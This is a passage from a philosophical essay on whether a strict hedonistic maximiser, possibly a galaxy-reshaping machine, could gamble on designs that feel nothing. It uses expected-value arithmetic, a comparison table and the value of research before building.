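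Brain activity can also become extremely regular without becoming pleasant. In deep sleep and in some epileptic seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire together, and people usually feel little or nothing. A defender can fairly reply that the theory is about the symmetry of the experience, not of the electrical signals. But there is no agreed method for turning a brain scan into a description of an experience, and until there is, a defender can dismiss almost any contrary result by saying that the scan measured the wrong thing.

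The theory is a specific guess about a question that most hedonists leave open, and the evidence for it is much too weak to justify reshaping a galaxy. If it is wrong, a machine that acted on it might fill space with regular patterns that feel nothing.

### Betting on the likely failure

A strict maximiser might choose a design without good evidence that it can feel anything. Suppose she can fill a galaxy with digital copies of human minds. Some people, Pearce among them, doubt that computers can feel anything, so she gives the copies a 90% chance of being conscious. If they are conscious, they will produce 1 unit of pleasure. She could instead use a strange new design that has only a 10% chance of being conscious but would produce 10 units if it were. The copies have an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the new design has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. She therefore chooses the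 new design, although it will probably feel nothing.

A commenter on *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* proposes dividing the resources among several designs. If the two designs succeed or fail independently, the results are as follows.

| Use of the galaxy | Expected pleasure | Chance that nothing feels anything |
|---|---|---|
| New design only | 1.0 | 90% |
| Copies of human minds only | 0.9 | 10% |
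| Half for each | 0.95 | 9% |

Most people would give up a twentieth of the expected pleasure to reduce the chance of an empty galaxy from 90% to 9%. A strict maximiser would not, because she considers only expected pleasure. She would also choose a design that was even less likely to work if it promised enough pleasure. A design with a 1% chance of producing 200 units of pleasure has an expected value of 2.0, which is higher than that of any design in the table.

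A pluralist faces some of the same uncertainty, because she also wants the future's inhabitants to be conscious. But unlike the hedonist, she has other reasons to fill the future with creatures who make friends and discoveries, and such creatures are likely to resemble the minds we know.

Her best defence is to find out more before she builds. If she could learn for certain through research whether the new design feels anything, she would use it in the one case in ten where it does, and otherwise make the copies. Her expected pleasure would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, so she should be willing to use nearly 45% of the galaxy's resources to get the answer. Even a strict maximiser therefore has a strong reason to wait, provided the answer can be found. The post's author doubts that anyone could ever establish by experiment what a paperclip machine feels. And if rivals like those in Bostrom's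 scenarios were taking other galaxies while she waited, the hedonist might have to choose before she knew.
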